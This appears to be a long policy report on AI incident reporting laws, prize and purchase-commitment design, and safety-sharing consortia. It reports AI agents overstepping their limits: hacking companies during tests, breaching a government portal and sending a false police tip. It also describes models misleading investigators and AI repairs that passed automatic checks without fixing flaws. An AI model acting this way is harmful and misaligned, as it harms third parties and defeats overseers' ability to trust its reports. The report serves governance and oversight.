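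Fischer and Presta write that the AI Office found OpenAI's account insufficient and opened an investigation, which Euronews calls the first enforcement test of the EU's AI rules (*EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). According to Constantin's *'AI must remain under human direction'* (2026), the inquiry also covers Anthropic, whose models hacked three companies during cybersecurity tests, and lawyers dispute how far the Act reaches. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, only three weeks after it gained the power to enforce the rules.

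GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* (2026), a brief from an AI governance think tank, criticizes EU rules for requiring neither an independent investigation after a firm reports an incident nor routine sharing of lessons with the rest of the industry. After the attack, OpenAI chose to publish a technical report and let in outside investigators. The investigators identified concrete lessons, but GovAI says the limited scope of their work left important questions open. Other developers could learn from the attack mainly because OpenAI was willing to talk about it.

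### Three clocks

One of Anthropic's models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026. Anthropic detected the false tip in late September and told the police in early October. Hoefer uses the case to distinguish when an incident happens, when the firm detects it, and when the firm notifies someone. Detection took about two months or more, and notification took another week or two.

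A legal deadline that starts at discovery affects only the time between discovery and notification. If California's rule had covered the false tip, Anthropic could probably have met the 15-day limit. New York's 72-hour limit would have brought the news forward by days, but only better monitoring could have shortened the months before discovery.

In other cases the firm knew about the incident but was slow to report it. OpenAI waited a month after discovering that one of its agents had breached Australia's Medicare statistics portal, then told the government by emailing a general public inbox. Google took nearly two months to tell the public that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and did so only when the *Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. A short reporting deadline would help with delays like these, but only if the law covered the incident.

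A regulator can track all three clocks if its form asks for all three dates. California's statute, which Counsel Stack reproduces, requires the form to include the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short description and whether it arose from the developer's internal use of the model. The list omits the date of discovery, although the 15-day deadline runs from that date. New York's list has the same four items, according to IRMI. Both offices could add the date of discovery when they design their forms.

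### Where to set the threshold

Lawmakers can define a reportable incident by its outcome, by the system's behaviour, or by a list of named events. They can also invite reports of anything that looks unsafe. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) compares reporting systems in nine American industries, including aviation, nuclear power, rail, medicines and pesticides. It finds that compulsory reporting generally applies to severe harm.

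Requiring reports only for serious outcomes makes incidents easy to verify and keeps the number of reports manageable, but the regulator has to wait until someone is harmed. An agent that breaks into a company's servers might later break into a hospital's because of the same weakness in its controls. The federal definition of a control incident focuses on behaviour, so it would cover the Hugging Face attack. GovAI also wants reporting duties to include incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use. California's form already has a question about internal use, so the main obstacle there is the requirement for physical harm.

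Behaviour is harder to define than death, and firms can exploit vague wording. Wei and Heim describe how some American carmakers, when the rules on handing over documents about safety defects were unclear, denied that defects existed or were related to safety. One later recalled vehicles for the faults it had denied. Precise wording can fail too, as when some state laws on data breaches exempted encrypted data and companies didn't report breaches even if thieves had taken the encryption key as well. States that closed this loophole saw a 13.1% fall in consumer complaints about data breaches. A definition of AI incidents needs examples, and somebody has to revise it when firms find gaps.

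The laws also set a threshold for the model, at 10²⁶ operations of computing power. This threshold is easy to measure and confines the duty to a few firms that can afford to comply. But computing power is a poor guide to what a model does once someone gives it tools and lets it act. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, cite an experiment in which University of Toronto researchers showed that freely available models, running locally, could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. They propose criteria based on a system's autonomy, its tools and the setting in which people use it. Those criteria would cover far more firms, many of them small, so a lighter duty would suit them better than a 72-hour deadline.

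A regulator can set more than one threshold, requiring a brief report within days for severe harm and a quarterly summary for uninstructed behaviour that hurt nobody. Wei and Heim suggest that firms facing the most severe incidents could file a first notice quickly and add the results of their investigation later. California already lets developers amend a report.

### Whether to include near misses

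In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, fewer than 1% of reported safety incidents caused major harm and 82% caused none. By another estimate, there are up to 300 near misses for every harmful event. If an agent's fault causes harm once in 3 million tasks, and there are 300 near misses for each harm, a near miss occurs once in 10,000 tasks. A developer would then have a 95% chance of seeing at least one near miss within 30,000 tasks, but would need 9 million tasks to have the same chance of seeing the harm.

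This head start is useful only if near misses and harms have the same causes. Some behaviour looks alarming in a test but rarely leads to harm, and Hoefer notes that enough reports would help identify it.

GovAI recommends making near-miss reports compulsory. The argument is that a firm with weak controls has the least reason to volunteer evidence of them. However, most near-miss systems in other industries are voluntary, for good reasons. A near miss often leaves no trace outside the firm, so a regulator will struggle to prove that anyone concealed it. Wei and Heim also found agreement among researchers that firms and workers who report their own near misses shouldn't face punishment, since nobody came to harm.

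AI agents could also produce too many near misses to report individually. The federal guidance defines a near miss as an event that created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident. An agent that tries a forbidden command and is blocked might fit that definition, and a busy developer could record thousands of such blocks a day. A sensible compromise would require individual reports when only the last safeguard or luck stopped the agent, and counts for everything else.

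### Who should report

Developers are the obvious choice to file reports because they are few and they hold the logs. Similarly, an analysis that Wei and Heim cite estimates that manufacturers, who are legally required to report, file 90% of the medical device reports in the FDA's central database.

But developers don't see every problem. GovAI points out that the public learned of the recent AI incidents from independent researchers, breached companies and government evaluators as well as from developers. In a European Commission poll on consumer products, 81% of people who had a problem told the retailer or service provider, 26% told the manufacturer and 10% told a government agency. By analogy, a hospital or the firm that sold it a note-taker will usually hear of a fault before the developer of the underlying model does. A developer that publishes its weights for anyone to download may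 never hear of it, which is why Matias and Zhang want reporting to cover everyone in the supply chain.

Extra sources can add both reports and details, as they do in aviation. An estimated 91% of commercial airliners' collisions with birds and other wildlife are reported. Most reports come through one central system, but at least ten others contribute. Air traffic staff supply 7% of all reports and add details to another 7% that someone else already filed.

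More reporters also mean more duplicates and more complaints unrelated to safety. American cybersecurity is an example to avoid, with at least 45 reporting requirements spread over 22 federal agencies. The US Coast Guard's National Response Center is a better model. It takes reports of oil spills, rail accidents and suspicious activity at sea in one place, and its staff forward each report to the agency that needs it. California and New York can also spare firms some duplication, because both may accept a report made under a federal rule at least as strict as their own, but no such rule exists yet.

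California accepts reports from the public, but its Office of Emergency Services is required to review only those from developers. Volunteers fill some of the gap with public databases. The largest, the AI Incident Database, holds more than 2,000 reports of harm. Wei and Heim value these databases for making risks visible, but find that they often lack the technical details needed to prevent similar incidents, partly because few firms contribute.

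To report an incident, an outsider also has to know whose system caused it. A company that finds an AI agent in its servers may have the best evidence of what happened but see only anonymous requests. GovAI therefore recommends more reliable ways of tracing an agent to its developer or operator.

### Exposure counts

Neither state requires reports to include how often people used the system. Suppose developer A reports 12 incidents in a year and developer B reports 3. If A's agents completed 40 million tasks and B's completed 1 million, A had 0.3 reported incidents per million tasks and B had 3. Without the task counts, A looks four times as bad as B, although its reported rate is a tenth of B's.

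A regulator could ask for a usage count in every incident report, require regular usage totals for each product and version, or leave researchers with access to health or other records to estimate incident rates. A count in each report costs almost nothing, but it covers only firms that have had an incident, so a product with no reports would never enter the comparison. Regular totals would include those products. Large developers already have to send California a summary every three months of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, and New York will require the same, so developers could add a table of usage to that summary.

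Firms will object that usage figures are commercially sensitive. A regulator could accept ranges, such as 10 to 30 million tasks, which would still be precise enough to distinguish a common failure from a rare one. Choosing the unit is harder, because a single agent task may last a minute or a day. Developers would have to agree whether to count tasks, hours or actions.

Counts wouldn't fix underreporting, which is as serious here as it is for drug reactions. A developer that searches hard for incidents will report more of them per million tasks than one that doesn't look. If journalists or buyers then rank firms by that rate, they will penalize the more careful firm. The regulator should publish the rates alongside a description of how each firm monitors its systems, or withhold them until the methods are comparable.

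### Keeping the evidence

The false police tip also shows why it matters how long firms keep their logs. If a firm deletes detailed logs after 30 days and takes two months to notice an incident, its investigators will have little evidence. A rule that requires firms to preserve evidence once they discover an incident doesn't help, because the detailed logs are already gone by then.

Keeping everything for years would solve this, but conversation logs contain medical and personal details, and a large archive attracts thieves. A compromise is to keep full logs of high-risk agent activity for perhaps six months, keep less detailed records of the rest, and preserve everything relevant as soon as someone raises a suspicion. The firm should also keep the model version and its instructions, since investigators can't rerun an incident on a model that no longer exists.

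GovAI recommends that the rules specify what data developers must preserve. The federal guidance calls for tamper-resistant logs and a reconstruction of what the agents did, and signatories to the EU's code keep their incident documentation for at least five years. A specific list matters because, as Wei and Heim report, firms that fear litigation may deliberately write less down. A general duty to keep "relevant records" doesn't require a firm to create records that its lawyers have advised against.

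### Who investigates, and who sees the findings

Having the developer investigate costs the least, because it knows the system and can start at once. The EU's code takes this approach, with an analysis of root causes due within 60 days of resolving the incident. But a developer has an interest in finding a narrow cause that it has already fixed. Outside investigators invited by the developer are more credible, but the developer still decides what they may see, as OpenAI did after the Hugging Face attack.

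A fourth arrangement comes from American transport, where the National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents but has no power to regulate. A regulator can demand documents, but firms will answer its questions defensively because it can also fine them. The board lets outside experts and interested parties take part in its investigations, and firms cooperate partly because taking part gives them access to what it finds. GovAI wants independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. A similar board would be a good way to provide them, although it would need to hire people who could earn high salaries in industry.

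Matias and Zhang argue that training can reward AI models for misleading testers and investigators, and that there is not yet a reliable way to reduce this problem. Investigators should therefore trust logs and reruns over a model's own account of why it acted.

Findings have to reach someone who can use them. California exempts incident reports from its public records law, but its Office of Emergency Services must send the governor and legislature an annual report with anonymised, combined information about the incidents it has reviewed. The first is due on 1 January 2027, according to the state's official entry for the report. Illinois also exempts incident reports from its public records law, and its annual report starts only in 2029, according to KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026).

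Confidentiality encourages firms to be frank and keeps instructions for an attack away from criminals. But other developers can learn from a combined report only that something happened, and perhaps how often, not what to change. With so few developers covered, readers may still be able to identify a firm after its name is removed. And if the office counts only incidents above the legal threshold, its first report could leave out the Hugging Face attack, the most discussed AI incident of the year.

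Publishing reports in full would help other firms most but would discourage candour. It would be better to publish the cause, the safeguard that failed and the fix, and to withhold working details of any vulnerability until firms have repaired it. GovAI recommends that developers draw up plans to fix failures, that someone check whether they carry out those plans, and that the lessons reach the whole industry. A group of developers can also share more sensitive findings among themselves.

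### When a candid report becomes evidence

A report is most useful when it specifies what failed, when the engineers knew about it and which safeguard fell short. Hoefer observes that the same report would help a plaintiff, regulator or prosecutor show what the company knew and when.

Suppose a fault has caused $10 million of harm. Victims have a 20% chance of tracing the harm to the developer and winning compensation if the developer doesn't report the fault, and an 80% chance if it does. Reporting raises the developer's expected bill from $2 million to $8 million. If the state has a 20% chance of discovering an unreported incident, a $1 million fine adds only $200,000 to the expected cost of not reporting. The fine would have to be more than $30 million for reporting to be cheaper. A firm may still report to protect its reputation or because it thinks it should, but the law gives it little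 financial reason to.

Aviation has dealt with this by giving the reports to somebody who can't punish the reporter. Pilots, air traffic controllers and other staff report mistakes and hazards to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs for the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). NASA removes identifying details, looks for hazards and warns the industry about them. The FAA generally can't use a report, such as a pilot's admission of a wrong turn, to take enforcement action, but there are exceptions, including accidents and crimes.

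The system has received more than 2 million reports since 1975, and Wei and Heim credit it with revealing hazards that no other source had shown. They attribute its success to NASA's independence, the protection it offers people who report, and the FAA's decision to involve the industry in designing it. Copying the rules hasn't been enough to make similar schemes succeed elsewhere. NASA also runs one for American railways, but only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined, and some later left because they thought it ineffective.

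AI looks more like rail than aviation in several ways. Developers compete fiercely and guard technical details. AI workers have almost no unions, whereas unions help run some of aviation's other voluntary schemes. Harms from AI are spread over many industries, so no single regulator knows all the people who would report. Aviation's system relies on individuals, who can admit a mistake without asking their employer's lawyers. The closest equivalent for AI would take confidential reports from engineers, clinicians and other users, as well as from firms, and keep them with a body that has no power to fine anyone.

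For firms, the usual proposal is a safe harbour, meaning legal protection for those who report in good faith. GovAI recommends trying one. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* proposes protecting developers from liability arising from taking part in a reporting scheme. It also suggests a kind of bond for voluntary schemes, which each developer would pay in advance and get back in stages as long as it took part in good faith.

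The objection to a safe harbour is that a firm that ignored an obvious danger could report it and make it harder for its victims to sue. How serious this is depends on whether the firm would have reported anyway. In the example, suppose the protection keeps the report out of court but leaves victims free to find other evidence. If the firm would otherwise have stayed silent, its victims still have their 20% chance and everyone else gains the information. If it would have reported anyway, perhaps because a journalist already had the story, the protection costs victims $6 million in expected compensation and society learns nothing extra.

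Protection therefore makes most sense for near misses and for faults that nobody outside the firm could see. Near misses have no victims, so protecting those reports doesn't deprive anyone of compensation at the time. But someone could get hurt later if the firm leaves the fault in place, so the protection should lapse if the firm doesn't carry out its repair plan on time. It should never cover deliberate concealment. It should also apply only to the report, not to the underlying logs, so that a firm can't shield evidence by attaching it to the report.

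The evidence that safe harbours increase reporting is only suggestive. In one survey, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if lawyers couldn't obtain the reports. But people don't always do what they say they will, and doctors seldom give fear of litigation as a reason for not reporting drug reactions. Firms have more at stake than doctors, so the effect on them could be larger. GovAI suggests a limited trial, which would help to show whether safe harbours work, at little risk if it began with near misses.

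### What reporting costs

Finding and investigating incidents costs a firm more than filling in the report. Suppose a developer's agents carry out 1 million tasks a day and an automatic monitor flags one in 1,000 for a person to check. At five minutes each, the 1,000 flags take 83 hours a day to check, which is full-time work for about 12 people. Investigating the few real incidents adds to the cost. A firm that employs nobody to check the flags avoids these costs, and if the law covers only incidents the firm discovers, it also has less to report. A reporting law on its own can therefore discourage careful monitoring. Regulators can counter this by requiring a minimum level of monitoring and having auditors test it, for instance by planting fake incidents and timing how long the firm takes to find them.

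The state's costs depend mainly on the threshold for reporting. Suppose 20 firms each file 50 reports a year, and an official needs ten hours to read a report, ask questions and compare it with others. That work takes 10,000 hours a year, so the office needs about six full-time analysts. If a lower threshold brought in ten times as many reports, the office would need about 60 analysts, or the original six could spend only one hour on each report. An office that can't hire that many people would learn more by collecting fewer reports and reading them properly.

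Stanford HAI's *Adverse Event Reporting for AI* (2025) argues that a reporting system doesn't necessarily need massive new spending, because a government can start small and expand. That is sound advice on timing, but it leaves open how much the analysts will cost. New York has assigned that cost to large developers, which must pay a proportionate share of the cost of administering its law. A developer that doesn't pay faces a penalty of $1,000 a day.

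Some evidence suggests that compulsory reports can be worth the expense. Wei and Heim cite a 2023 study of American laws that require firms to report cybersecurity incidents to state attorneys general. Complaints of identity theft fell by an average of 10.1%, possibly because firms took more care when they expected to have to report incidents. If so, part of the benefit came before anyone read a report. That is encouraging for AI, but the effect depends on firms expecting the law to cover their failures, and the American AI laws leave out most of them.

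## When to offer a prize or a purchase commitment

Incident reports may show that AI note-takers invent allergies, but somebody still has to build a safeguard that catches these errors. If a funder knows which firm can do this, it can give that firm a grant. Otherwise it can describe the result it wants and offer a prize to whoever achieves it.

With a grant, the funder pays for the work in advance and loses the money if the work fails. With a prize, it pays only for success, and the entrants bear the cost of every failed attempt. The prize rules can also require the winner to publish its method or release its software. They can require the same of losers, but only if entrants agree when they enter.

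An advance purchase commitment also pays only for success, but instead of paying a lump sum, the funder promises to buy a product or to add to the price that other buyers pay. The developer earns money only as people take up the product, and usually has to cap its price in return. The commitment protects the developer against hold-up. Once a developer has spent its money, a large buyer can insist on a price too low to recover the cost, and a developer that expects this will invest too little. *Designing Advance Market Commitments for New Vaccines* (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, 2022) presents the first formal model of such commitments as a solution to hold-up.

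### A century of prizes for farm machinery

*Inducement Prizes and Innovation* (Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas, 2011) studies the Royal Agricultural Society of England's annual shows from 1839 to 1939. Inventors entered 15,032 machines and tools, and the society gave 1,986 awards. It announced a year ahead which kinds of machine could win money or medals, and its engineers then tested the entries, for instance by running reapers on a working farm. The paper examines whether a kind of machine attracted more entrants and patents when the society offered more in prizes for it.

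Over the whole century, doubling the prize money in a field was associated with 7% more entrants, and each extra medal with 12% more. Doubling the number of cash prizes was associated with 23% more entrants, but raising their average value didn't attract more. The prize money covered only about a third of the sale price of a single winning machine. Winners could expect to earn much more from sales to farmers who trusted the society's approval.

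Such comparisons can mislead because the society may have offered prizes in fields where inventors were already busy. The best evidence therefore comes from 1856 to 1872, when the society rotated its prizes among three groups of machines on a fixed cycle. In those years, an extra medal was associated with 8% more patents in the field, and doubling the prize money with less than 1% more. Over the full century, neither medals nor money had a statistically significant effect on patents. There is therefore much stronger evidence that prizes attract entrants than that they produce inventions.

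Some inventors may also have delayed their work until their field's turn for a prize, or patented machines they otherwise would not have. In 2011 Brunt and colleagues concluded that inventors moving from other fields could not explain the increase in patents. In the published version, *Inducement prizes and innovation* (Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas, 2012), they wrote that such moves could explain part of it.

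The judges withheld a prize when no entry was good enough. In 1877 they refused to give a gold medal to any of the sheaf-binding machines, and the next year they gave it to an improved model from the American maker Cyrus McCormick. These rigorous trials cost about £2,000 a year in 1878, while cash awards averaged roughly £150 a show over the century (in 1871 prices). A funder that budgets only for the prize money may therefore leave out the larger expense.

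### The promise to buy pneumococcal vaccine

In 2007 five governments and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion towards vaccines against pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes pneumonia and meningitis. The bacterium was then killing more than 700,000 young children a year in developing countries. Gavi, an alliance that funds vaccines for low-income countries, ran the scheme from 2009. Kremer, Levin and Snyder, who helped design the scheme, describe it in *Advance Market Commitments* (2020).

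Manufacturers signed ten-year contracts that capped the price at $3.50 a dose, and each earned a share of the fund proportional to the supply it promised. A firm that promised 30 million doses a year, out of a projected need for 200 million, was due 15% of the fund, or $225 million. It received this as an extra $3.50 on each of its first 64 million doses, about a fifth of the 300 million it had promised over ten years. Linking the money to promised supply matters because a sole supplier paid only a bonus per dose could build a small factory and still collect the whole fund, but more slowly.

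GSK and Pfizer signed the first contracts to supply the pneumococcal vaccine in 2010. By 2016, eligible countries were receiving more than 160 million doses a year, enough for over 50 million children. Kremer and colleagues compare the rollout with that of the rotavirus vaccine, which Gavi bought over a similar period without such a commitment. Coverage in the eligible countries caught up with the global rate almost five years faster for the pneumococcal vaccine, and shortages were less severe. They concede that nobody knows what would have happened without the commitment.

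The medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières was far more critical. Its *Analysis and Critique of the Advance Market Commitment (AMC)* (2020) reports that shortages reached 29 million doses between 2012 and 2014 and delayed the pneumococcal vaccine's introduction in 23 countries. Pfizer and GSK, which received 82% of the fund, had expanded capacity only enough to meet their contracts. Boston Consulting Group's *The Advance Market Commitment Pilot for Pneumococcal Vaccines* (2015), an evaluation for Gavi, traces part of the problem to the buyer, UNICEF, which ordered less than the forecast demand to keep money for a third manufacturer. That manufacturer didn't qualify until 2019.

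Boston Consulting Group also found that both firms had built extra capacity because of the commitment, although they had already planned some of the expansion. By March 2015 the commitment had paid out $851 million, but Gavi had provided another $1.18 billion for the same vaccine, so the extra supply can't be credited to the commitment alone. In its final evaluation, Gavi concluded that the commitment had increased supply by making manufacturers more confident of demand, though demand might well have been high anyway.

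The commitment probably sped up supply, but not enough to meet demand. Neither evaluation found that it sped up research. The first two vaccines were already at an advanced stage of development when the donors chose their target, so the scheme is a poor guide to paying for something nobody has yet invented.

### DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

From 2023 to 2025, the US defence research agency DARPA and its health counterpart, ARPA-H, ran a contest for AI systems that find and repair security flaws in open-source software without human help. Seven of the 42 teams in the semifinal advanced, and each was to receive $2 million, according to DARPA (2024). The top three teams in the August 2025 final won $4 million, $3 million and $1.5 million, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). So $14 million of the $22.5 million in prizes from the two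 rounds went to teams that still had a year's work to finance.

For the final, the organisers planted 63 flaws in real programs and left the systems to work for about 143 hours. Each team had $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of AI model credits. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes the scoring.

| What a system submitted | Points |
|---|---|
| An input that triggers a flaw | 1 to 2 |
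| A repair that removes the flaw and keeps the program working | 3 to 6 |
| A correct verdict on somebody else's report of a flaw | 0.5 to 1 |
| A link between findings about the same flaw | −7 to 7 |

A submission earned full points if it was made immediately and half if it was made at the last minute. Systems also lost points for inaccuracy. If half of a system's submissions on a task were wrong, it lost 6% of its score for that task, and if 60% were wrong, it lost 13%. The team Theori lost 16.3 points to these penalties, which dropped it from second place to third, 8.7 points behind Trail of Bits.

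Together, the seven systems found 54 of the planted flaws and repaired 43. DARPA also counted 18 flaws nobody had planted, and Zhang and colleagues later counted 25. DARPA put the cost at about $152 per task, far below many rewards for human bug hunters, but that figure can't include the two years of development.

Team Atlanta won with 392.8 points, against 219.4 for Trail of Bits. Zhang and colleagues attribute much of its lead to reliability, since its two closest rivals stopped working partway through. A standard testing tool could find about half the flaws, and a basic AI agent could repair about half. The researchers conclude that a system that reliably applied these basic techniques would have finished in the top three. This result is good for software maintainers who need a tool that keeps running, but less good for a funder hoping for new science.

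DARPA announced that all seven systems would become open source, and four were available the same day. By February 2026 outsiders could use the systems, but the full competition database had not yet been released. The organisers had designed the logs for scoring and live monitoring, so Zhang and colleagues often couldn't tell why a system had missed a particular flaw. A funder that wants to learn from a competition as well as pick a winner should specify in the rules what the logs must record.

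DARPA was paying for a tool, which is easier to score than knowledge about safe deployment. The organisers knew where they had hidden the flaws, and software could check whether a repair stopped the crash. Nobody has a similar set of correct answers for how clinicians should work with an AI note-taker.

### Which targets suit a prize

A prize works when the funder can state the target in advance and test entries cheaply and honestly, and when entrants can finance the work until the prize pays out. Two questions about AI note-takers show the difference between a problem that suits a prize and one that doesn't.

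| | A monitor that catches invented medicines and allergies | How a hospital's staff adapt over two years |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Catch 90% of them, with false alarms on at most 2 in 1,000 sound notes | Nobody knows beforehand what a good answer would look like |
| Test | Run every entry on the same hidden notes | Repeat the study, or trust the entrant's account |
| Finance | A few developers for some months | Two years of research staff and access to hospitals |

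The target has to include a false-alarm rate. Suppose 1 note in 200 contains an invented medicine or allergy. A monitor that catches 90% of these errors would find 45 of the 50 in 10,000 notes. If it also flags 0.2% of the correct notes, it raises 20 false alarms, and about two-thirds of its warnings are right. If it flags 5% of them, it raises nearly 500 false alarms, only one warning in 12 is right, and clinicians would soon ignore it.

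At that rate, the organisers would have to check 100,000 notes against recordings of the consultations to collect 500 real errors. At five minutes a note, this would take more than 8,000 hours. Planting 500 errors in accurate notes would take a small fraction of that time, but planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones. A reasonable compromise is to use planted errors to choose a shortlist and real ones to choose the winner.

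The question about staff meets none of the three conditions, and a prize could bias the answer. If the funder paid for proof that clinicians check notes less carefully over time, researchers would have a reason to find it. A public pilot suits this open-ended question better, because the funder pays for the work whatever the result. A prize could still help with a narrower part of the problem, such as developing software that uses editing records to estimate how carefully a clinician has read a note. Organisers could test the software by planting errors in notes and checking whether it predicts which clinicians miss them.

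### Setting the purse

Suppose developing a monitor costs a firm £200,000, each firm has a 30% chance of meeting the target, and a working monitor is worth £3.5 million to hospitals and patients. If several firms succeed, each is equally likely to win.

1. With n entrants, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7ⁿ. With five entrants it is 83%.
2. Each entrant's chance of winning is that figure divided by n, or 16.6% with five.
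3. A firm enters if its chance of winning multiplied by the purse at least covers its costs. A purse of £1.25 million is worth £208,000 to each of five entrants, so five enter. With a sixth, it would be worth only £184,000 to each, so the sixth stays out.

| Purse | Entrants | Chance that someone succeeds | Entrants' total costs | Average value of the result, minus those costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
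| £0.6 million | 0 | 0% | £0 | £0 |
| £1.25 million | 5 | 83% | £1 million | £1.9 million |
| £2.1 million | 10 | 97% | £2 million | £1.4 million |
| £4.1 million | 20 | 99.9% | £4 million | −£0.5 million |

A prize of £600,000 attracts nobody, because even a firm with no rivals would expect to win only £180,000. A prize of £4.1 million attracts 20 firms that together spend more than the monitor is worth. But offering moderately too much is a smaller mistake than offering too little. Offering £2.1 million instead of £1.25 million wastes about £500,000, while offering £600,000 loses the whole £1.9 million.

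Kremer and colleagues defend the vaccine price on similar grounds. By one of their calculations, $3.50 a dose was better than $2 if the lower price carried even a 4% risk that manufacturers would refuse. That threshold depends heavily on how donors would have used the savings. MSF replies that donors could have offered less if they had insisted on seeing the manufacturers' costs. Kremer and colleagues accept that at least one firm would probably have taken a lower price, since both firms stayed when the price fell to $2.90.

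A prize doesn't save the funder money compared with grants. With a £1.25 million purse and an 83% chance of paying it, the funder spends £1.04 million on average. Grants of £200,000 to the same five firms would cost £1 million and give the same chance of success. The prize is better when the funder can't tell which five firms to back, because firms that doubt their own chances have a reason to stay out.

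The purse can be smaller if winning also brings in customers. If the winner expects £500,000 of extra profit from sales, a purse of £750,000 attracts the same five firms. The agricultural society's medals worked in much this way. But if the rules require the winner to give its software away, it loses some of those sales, and the purse must be larger to replace the lost profit.

The example also assumes that firms know how many rivals they have and care only about average returns. But each firm has an 83% chance of spending £200,000 and winning nothing, and a small firm may not survive that loss. The funder can help by paying part of the prize at a halfway stage, as DARPA did.

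### How prizes fail

Entrants may build something that passes the test without solving the problem. Zhang and colleagues had two basic AI agents, built on a model from early 2025, repair the planted flaws from the Cyber Challenge. Human reviewers found that 46 of the 110 repairs that passed every automatic check were wrong. One repair stopped a crash but gave images the wrong colours at their edges. Others cut off an endless loop after a fixed number of steps without removing its cause. The agents' repairs cost $341 in model fees, and checking them took two person-weeks.

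Luck can also get an entry that falls short of the target through. On a test with 500 errors, a monitor with a true catch rate of 88% has about a 9% chance of reaching the 90% target. If its maker can try ten times, on a fresh set of notes each time, the chance rises to more than 60%. If the notes stay the same, the maker can learn from each score how to pass. Organisers should keep the notes hidden and allow very few attempts. They can also hold back part of the prize money until the monitor has worked for several months in hospitals that the maker didn't choose.

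Entrants also duplicate one another's work. Brunt and colleagues note that 26 teams spent more than $100 million competing for a $10 million prize for suborbital spaceflight. The prize's sponsor got a great deal of work for its money, but the teams and their backers paid for that work. Some duplication is useful when nobody knows which approach will succeed. A qualifying round can limit unnecessary duplication, and requiring losers to publish what they tried would at least save others from repeating it.

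Finally, a winning product may go unused. The Cyber Challenge systems ran on large cloud clusters, while many open-source maintainers need something that runs cheaply on one machine. DARPA added $1.4 million in prizes for teams that integrated their technology into software relevant to critical infrastructure. Zhang and colleagues suggest that future organisers plan for adoption with the eventual users from the start and add a track with limited computing resources.

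A purchase commitment addresses this problem more directly. A health service could pledge £5 million, paid as £50 on each of the first 100,000 clinicians' licences for any monitor that passes the test, provided the supplier charges hospitals no more than £10 a licence. It matters that hospitals still pay something themselves. If they won't spend even £10 on a monitor that passed the test, the health service keeps most of its £5 million and can ask them why. The vaccine scheme's main achievement, extra manufacturing capacity, matters little here because software costs almost nothing to copy.

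## How to set up a consortium that shares safety findings

A prize can fund one team to build a monitor for AI note-takers, but no single hospital handles enough consultations to measure a rare harm. Hospitals can measure it together by forming a consortium, a group of organisations that share the cost and results of some of their work but otherwise stay independent.

The simplest advantage of a consortium is that its members split fixed costs. If a £2 million study would be worth £200,000 to each of 40 hospitals, none would fund it alone, but each would gain by paying a £50,000 share.

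Members that pool their records also have to agree on common measures. AI developers have begun to do this for jailbreaks, which are ways to get around a model's safeguards. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has proposed a common severity scale. The scale grades a jailbreak by the capability it unlocks, its scope and how easy it is to use.

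If the consortium publishes its findings, hospitals can free ride by staying out and getting the same benefit without paying. Keeping the findings from non-members prevents this but wastes much of the findings' value. As a compromise, the consortium can give members the findings before it publishes them. If getting them a year early is worth £60,000 to a hospital, it will pay a £50,000 fee. But a delay leaves other hospitals' patients exposed to known faults, so a consortium should never delay a safety warning.

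Members may also withhold the findings that matter most. Suppose ten hospitals of equal size join, and seven have one serious error per 1,000 notes while three have four. The true average is 1.9. If the three worst don't share their figures, the pooled rate is 1 and the problem goes unnoticed.

### What SEMATECH saved its members

In 1987, 14 American chip makers, including Intel and IBM, formed SEMATECH to improve their manufacturing methods. It spent about $200 million a year, and the US government paid almost half.

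Irwin and Klenow (1996), in *High-tech R&D subsidies*, considered two ways the chip consortium Sematech might have worked. Membership might have committed firms to research they would otherwise have left to others, which would have raised their total research spending by up to 1% of sales. Or it might have saved them from repeating one another's work, which would have lowered their spending. They compared 71 chip firms between 1970 and 1993, allowing for each firm's age and past spending and for industry-wide trends. Membership was associated with a drop in research spending equal to 1.0 to 1.8% of sales, or about $300 million a year, which was 9% of the industry's research spending. They concluded that members had mainly avoided duplication.

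The drop is relative to other firms. Members' average research spending rose from 10.5% of sales before 1988 to 11.4% afterwards, but non-members' rose much more, from 7.4% to 11.3%. The result depends on whether members would otherwise have followed the same trend as non-members. Firms also chose whether to join, and the sample included only six of the 14 members. *SEMATECH Revisited*, published by the National Academies, calls the effect small and marginally significant. That seems to understate its statistical significance, since all four estimates based on sales are more than 2.5 standard errors from zero, but non-members may still be a poor comparison.

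Irwin and Klenow point out that if a consortium only saves its members from duplicating work, they have every reason to pay for it themselves. Public money is easier to justify for work that members would otherwise neglect, or for sharing the results with outsiders. A funder should judge a safety consortium by how many faults its members found and fixed rather than by their spending, because a fall in spending could mean either less duplication or less safety work.

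### Why airlines share

American airlines pool safety data through a programme called Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS). It had seven participating organisations in 2007, 42 in 2012 and more than 275 in 2025. They contribute data from aircraft, along with safety reports from crews and mechanics. According to ASIAS, a nonprofit called MITRE holds the airlines' data with identifying details removed. Individual pilots report mistakes confidentially to NASA under a separate scheme.

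In return for sharing data, airlines get safety information they can't produce alone. NBAA, the business aviation association, notes that many operators don't generate enough data to understand their own risks. Since 2010, airlines have been able to compare their safety performance with an anonymous industry average, according to ASIAS's *About* page. Membership is free, but only for organisations that share data. Airlines also fly similar aircraft into the same airports, so one airline's close call is a useful warning to others.

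ASIAS has completed more than 150 studies, which led to 24 sets of voluntary safety measures. Three of those sets came from an early study of alarms that warn pilots they are too close to the ground. It is harder to say how many accidents the measures prevented. Aviation's best-known figure, an 83% fall in fatality risk, covers the ten years before ASIAS existed, when an earlier partnership was operating, according to MITRE.

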